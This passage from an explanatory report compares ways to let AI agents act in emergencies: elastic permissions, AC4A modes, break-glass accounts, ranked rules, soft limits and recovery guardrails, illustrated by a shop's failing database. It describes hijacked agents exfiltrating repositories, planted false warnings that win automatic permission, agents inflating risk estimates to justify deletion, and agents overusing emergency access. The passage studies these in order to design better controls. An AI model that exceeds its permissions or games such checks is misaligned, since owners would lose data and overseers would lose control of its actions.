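In the paper's example, power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Hardening raises the price after repeated requests. Stiffness rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to change or send things. An agent with all three could follow an instruction planted in the text and leak the data. Having one of the three multiplies the price by 1.5 and having two multiplies it by 3, but the agent cannot buy the third.

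The figures come from a simulation with illustrative parameters, so they show how the rules work but not how real agents behave. A hijacked coding agent requests one private code repository per minute, and the price of what it holds climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. Its budget cannot cover the ninth, so its owner receives a single request, which grows to cover 22 repositories. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses the eight it had. By then it has held each for between 11 and 18 minutes, long enough to read them. The ceiling, not the price, stops the agent from publishing the code.

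The ceiling would probably stop the shop's agent too. Parkinson and colleagues recommend either putting irreversible powers in the ceiling or requiring approval for each use. Even if the owner let the agent obtain temporary permission to delete, investigating the fault might already have made it ineligible. It may have read customers' orders, which are sensitive, and error messages containing text that customers typed, which is untrusted. Both labels stay with the session after the agent gives up its access. Permission to change the database could then complete the combination forbidden by the rule against data theft, which would block the repair.

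Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, offer four ways to handle a request that an agent's permissions do not cover.

| Mode | What happens after a block | Likely result for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for permission | It waits for someone to wake up |
| Skip | The agent suggests a workaround or asks how to proceed | No permitted workaround frees any space |
| Infer | A language model drafts the permission and the user approves it | The decision is easier, but still needs a person |
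| YOLO | A language model drafts the permission and the system grants it | The agent deletes the table without waiting |

Sharma and Grossman describe the last mode as "not secure at all" apart from its log. An attacker who planted a false warning about disk space could obtain the same permission as an agent facing a real emergency. Their demonstrations include a tic-tac-toe program that blocks an agent from reading or deleting old games until the user allows it. They show that the checks work, but they don't measure how often the automatic mode would grant something harmful.

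### Emergency access with review afterwards

A break-glass account is named after the glass over a fire alarm. A hospital doctor can declare an emergency and use one to open the locked record of a patient they aren't treating. The doctor gets access at once, and somebody reviews the decision later. Computing departments keep emergency administrator accounts for similar reasons. This design suits novel emergencies better than most because the user doesn't have to show that the designers foresaw the emergency.

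Some systems use "break-glass" for a stricter rule. In Bindschaedler's design, an operator must authorise an irreversible action before it happens. The shop's database could fail before anyone answers that approval prompt.

Later review protects patients partly by deterring misuse, since a nurse who looks up a neighbour's record risks losing their job. Parkinson and colleagues observe that an agent has no fear of audit. Review is therefore unlikely to deter misuse by an agent, though it can lead to better limits on what the agent may do in future.

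Frequent use weakens the review. If staff open 1,000 records a month this way and reviewers can check only 50 at random, they have a 5 percent chance of catching any one misuse. Language-model agents might well overuse such access, as they did with the emergency options in Lee and colleagues' workplace tasks.

With a break-glass account, the shop's agent could delete the logs in seconds. If the auditor did need them, the review the next morning would show who deleted them but would not restore them.

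### Ranked rules

Another approach is to rank the rules by importance, so that when the agent cannot follow them all, it breaks the least important first. Driverless-car researchers call this ranking a rulebook, and they call the search for the least serious breach minimum-violation planning. For the car approaching a crate, the rules might be, in order, to harm nobody, to hit nothing and to stay in lane. If the next lane is empty, the car moves into it and breaks only the last rule. If it detects a cyclist there, it stays in lane and brakes, even if it hits the crate.

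A strict ranking gives small risks too much weight. If avoiding harm to people always comes first, a one-in-a-million chance of a hidden cyclist outweighs a certain collision with the crate, so the car would almost never sidestep. Under the break-even calculation for the same car, it could sidestep whenever that chance was below 2 percent.

Ranking the rules also fails when the conflict is within a single rule. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, simulated an autonomous ship protecting merchant vessels from pirates. Four attacks begin at once, and the ship can try to stop only one. It has the same duty to each vessel, so ranking its duties doesn't help it choose. In 1,000 simulated versions, a ship that considered both the likely ransom and its chance of arriving in time avoided more ransom on average than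 one that went to the nearest attack or the most valuable vessel. Learning from a memo that more merchant vessels now carry water cannons for defence can also change the best choice.

Another of their scenarios shows why the order may need to change partway through. A ship with limited fuel and urgent orders to return to port is searching for a sailor who has fallen overboard. Under a policy that simply weighed rescue against return, the ship sometimes abandoned a sailor it had already spotted. Under another, it could give up an unsuccessful search but never left a sailor it had found, and the overall results were nearly as good. Jones and colleagues relied on their own analysis of what people would expect and did not survey anyone.

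The shop's agent has much the same problem as the ship among the pirates. A rule against losing data covers both the old logs and any orders the database is writing when it stops. To choose between them, the agent needs information about the value of each, which the ranking does not include.

### Limits that give way at a price

Many of the shields for learning agents become stricter when they have less information. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, built one that can give way when it is uncertain. Five learned predictors, called critics, estimate whether a simulated four-legged robot will avoid failure over a short period. If the estimate falls too low, the shield adjusts the robot's action. The share of the full correction that it applies is

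‖a‖² / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ),

where ‖a‖ is how strongly the action affects predicted safety, σ is how much the critics disagree, and λ is the price of relaxing the limit. When the critics agree completely, the shield applies the full correction. With their setting of λ = 1,000 and a disagreement of 0.5, it still applies more than 99.9 percent if ‖a‖ is 1, but only 29 percent if ‖a‖ is 0.01. The limit therefore gives way mainly when the critics disagree and adjusting the action would make little difference anyway.

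The robot trained on flat ground and then faced rough ground and sudden pushes, where it succeeded more often than an unshielded robot and one with an earlier type of learned shield. On rough ground, the critics predicted failures about 25 steps ahead, or half a second, compared with 17 steps for an earlier predictor. Looking further ahead helped up to a point, but with a horizon of 50 steps instead of 25, the shield tended to become too cautious. These comparisons test the whole system, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from letting the robot depart from the limit.

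The shield would still fail in an emergency if all five critics made the same error, which could happen because they learn from the same data. The limit would then stay rigid. A faulty sensor could cause the opposite problem by making the critics disagree, which could loosen a limit that the robot needed.

A soft limit for the shop could put a price on deleting the logs. If losing the logs would cost 5,000, losing the database would cost 20,000, and deleting the logs would certainly save the database, then deletion is worthwhile when the chance of otherwise losing the database is above 25 percent. But if the agent supplies that estimate, a hijacked agent could justify deletion by reporting a high number.

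### A recovery instead of a refusal

Most guardrails for language models respond to danger by refusing. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained one to substitute a safer action. In their main test, a language model steers a simulated car that moves at a constant 10 metres per second. The guardrail estimates how close the car would come to a collision or the edge of the road if it took the model's proposed action and then did everything possible to stay safe. When the estimate predicts failure, the guardrail replaces the model's steering with its own.

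The car reached its goal in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent when the guardrail's recovery policy steered throughout. A version given exact information about the car's surroundings reached the goal in 85.2 percent. GPT-5, on its lowest reasoning setting and with no special training, reached the goal in 39.5 percent.

In a separate test, a guardrail that could only refuse had the lowest failure rate, but only because each refusal ended the simulation. A real car would have kept moving after a refusal. The guardrail didn't help any more cars reach the goal.

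When the recovery guardrail could not recover from a proposed action, it flagged that action as unsafe only 56 percent of the time. It could also recover only by steering, so it could not help if obstacles blocked the whole road and the car had to brake.

Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail that warned a simulated driver, played by another language model, when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, or from 26.4 to 41.6 percent when the driver listened only to urgent-sounding advice. The guardrail received the correct manoeuvre in advance, so the test measured its ability to persuade. The shop's agent might need that ability to get an engineer to act quickly, but a hijacked agent could misuse it.

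A guardrail of this kind might block the deletion and make the database read-only. The shop would stop taking orders but keep its data, which is better than a crash. But the guardrail would have to learn that response in a simulator that included failing databases, and nobody can be sure that a simulator will include a novel emergency.

### Who may declare the emergency

The designs differ most in whose judgment triggers the exception.

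| Design | Who decides that there is an emergency | How fast | Could a confused or hijacked agent trigger it? | Is the damage reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Nobody needs to | As fast as the system can save a copy | Yes, but only for reversible actions | Yes, within the system |
| Elastic permissions | The agent, within its owner's limits | At once, if the budget covers it | Yes, up to the budget and the ceiling | Not necessarily |
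| AC4A, ask or infer | The user | When the user answers | Only by persuading the user | Depends on the permission |
| AC4A, YOLO | A language model | Seconds | Yes | Depends on the permission |
| Break-glass account | Whoever holds the account | Seconds | Yes, if the agent holds it | Not by the review |
| Ranked rules | The planner | As fast as it can plan | Yes, with false information | Not necessarily |
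| Soft limit | Software that estimates the risk | Almost at once | Possibly, through misleading inputs | Not necessarily |
| Substituted recovery | The guardrail | Almost at once | Possibly, but the guardrail chooses the action | Depends on the substitute |

A person is the hardest of these for a hijacked agent to control but also the slowest. A fault at a large hosting company could send hundreds of requests to the same engineer, as the blackout did to Waymo's remote workers. A separate automatic reviewer, like the one in Claude Code, could answer them all quickly. The reviewer would need evidence that the agent cannot alter, such as a disk reading taken directly from the storage system.

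The shop could build that evidence into a narrow exception. The agent would be allowed to delete this one table if the storage system reported less than 15 minutes of space left and the engineer on call had not answered within three minutes. That would leave about seven minutes in the example, and a planted message alone could not trigger the exception. But somebody would have to anticipate a full disk, so the exception would not help in a novel emergency.

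A nightly copy of the logs on a separate disk would cover more situations, because it would make deleting the table almost entirely reversible, whatever had gone wrong. The agent could then free the space immediately without guessing what an auditor might want. The copy would also have to be beyond the agent's reach, unlike the backups at PocketOS.
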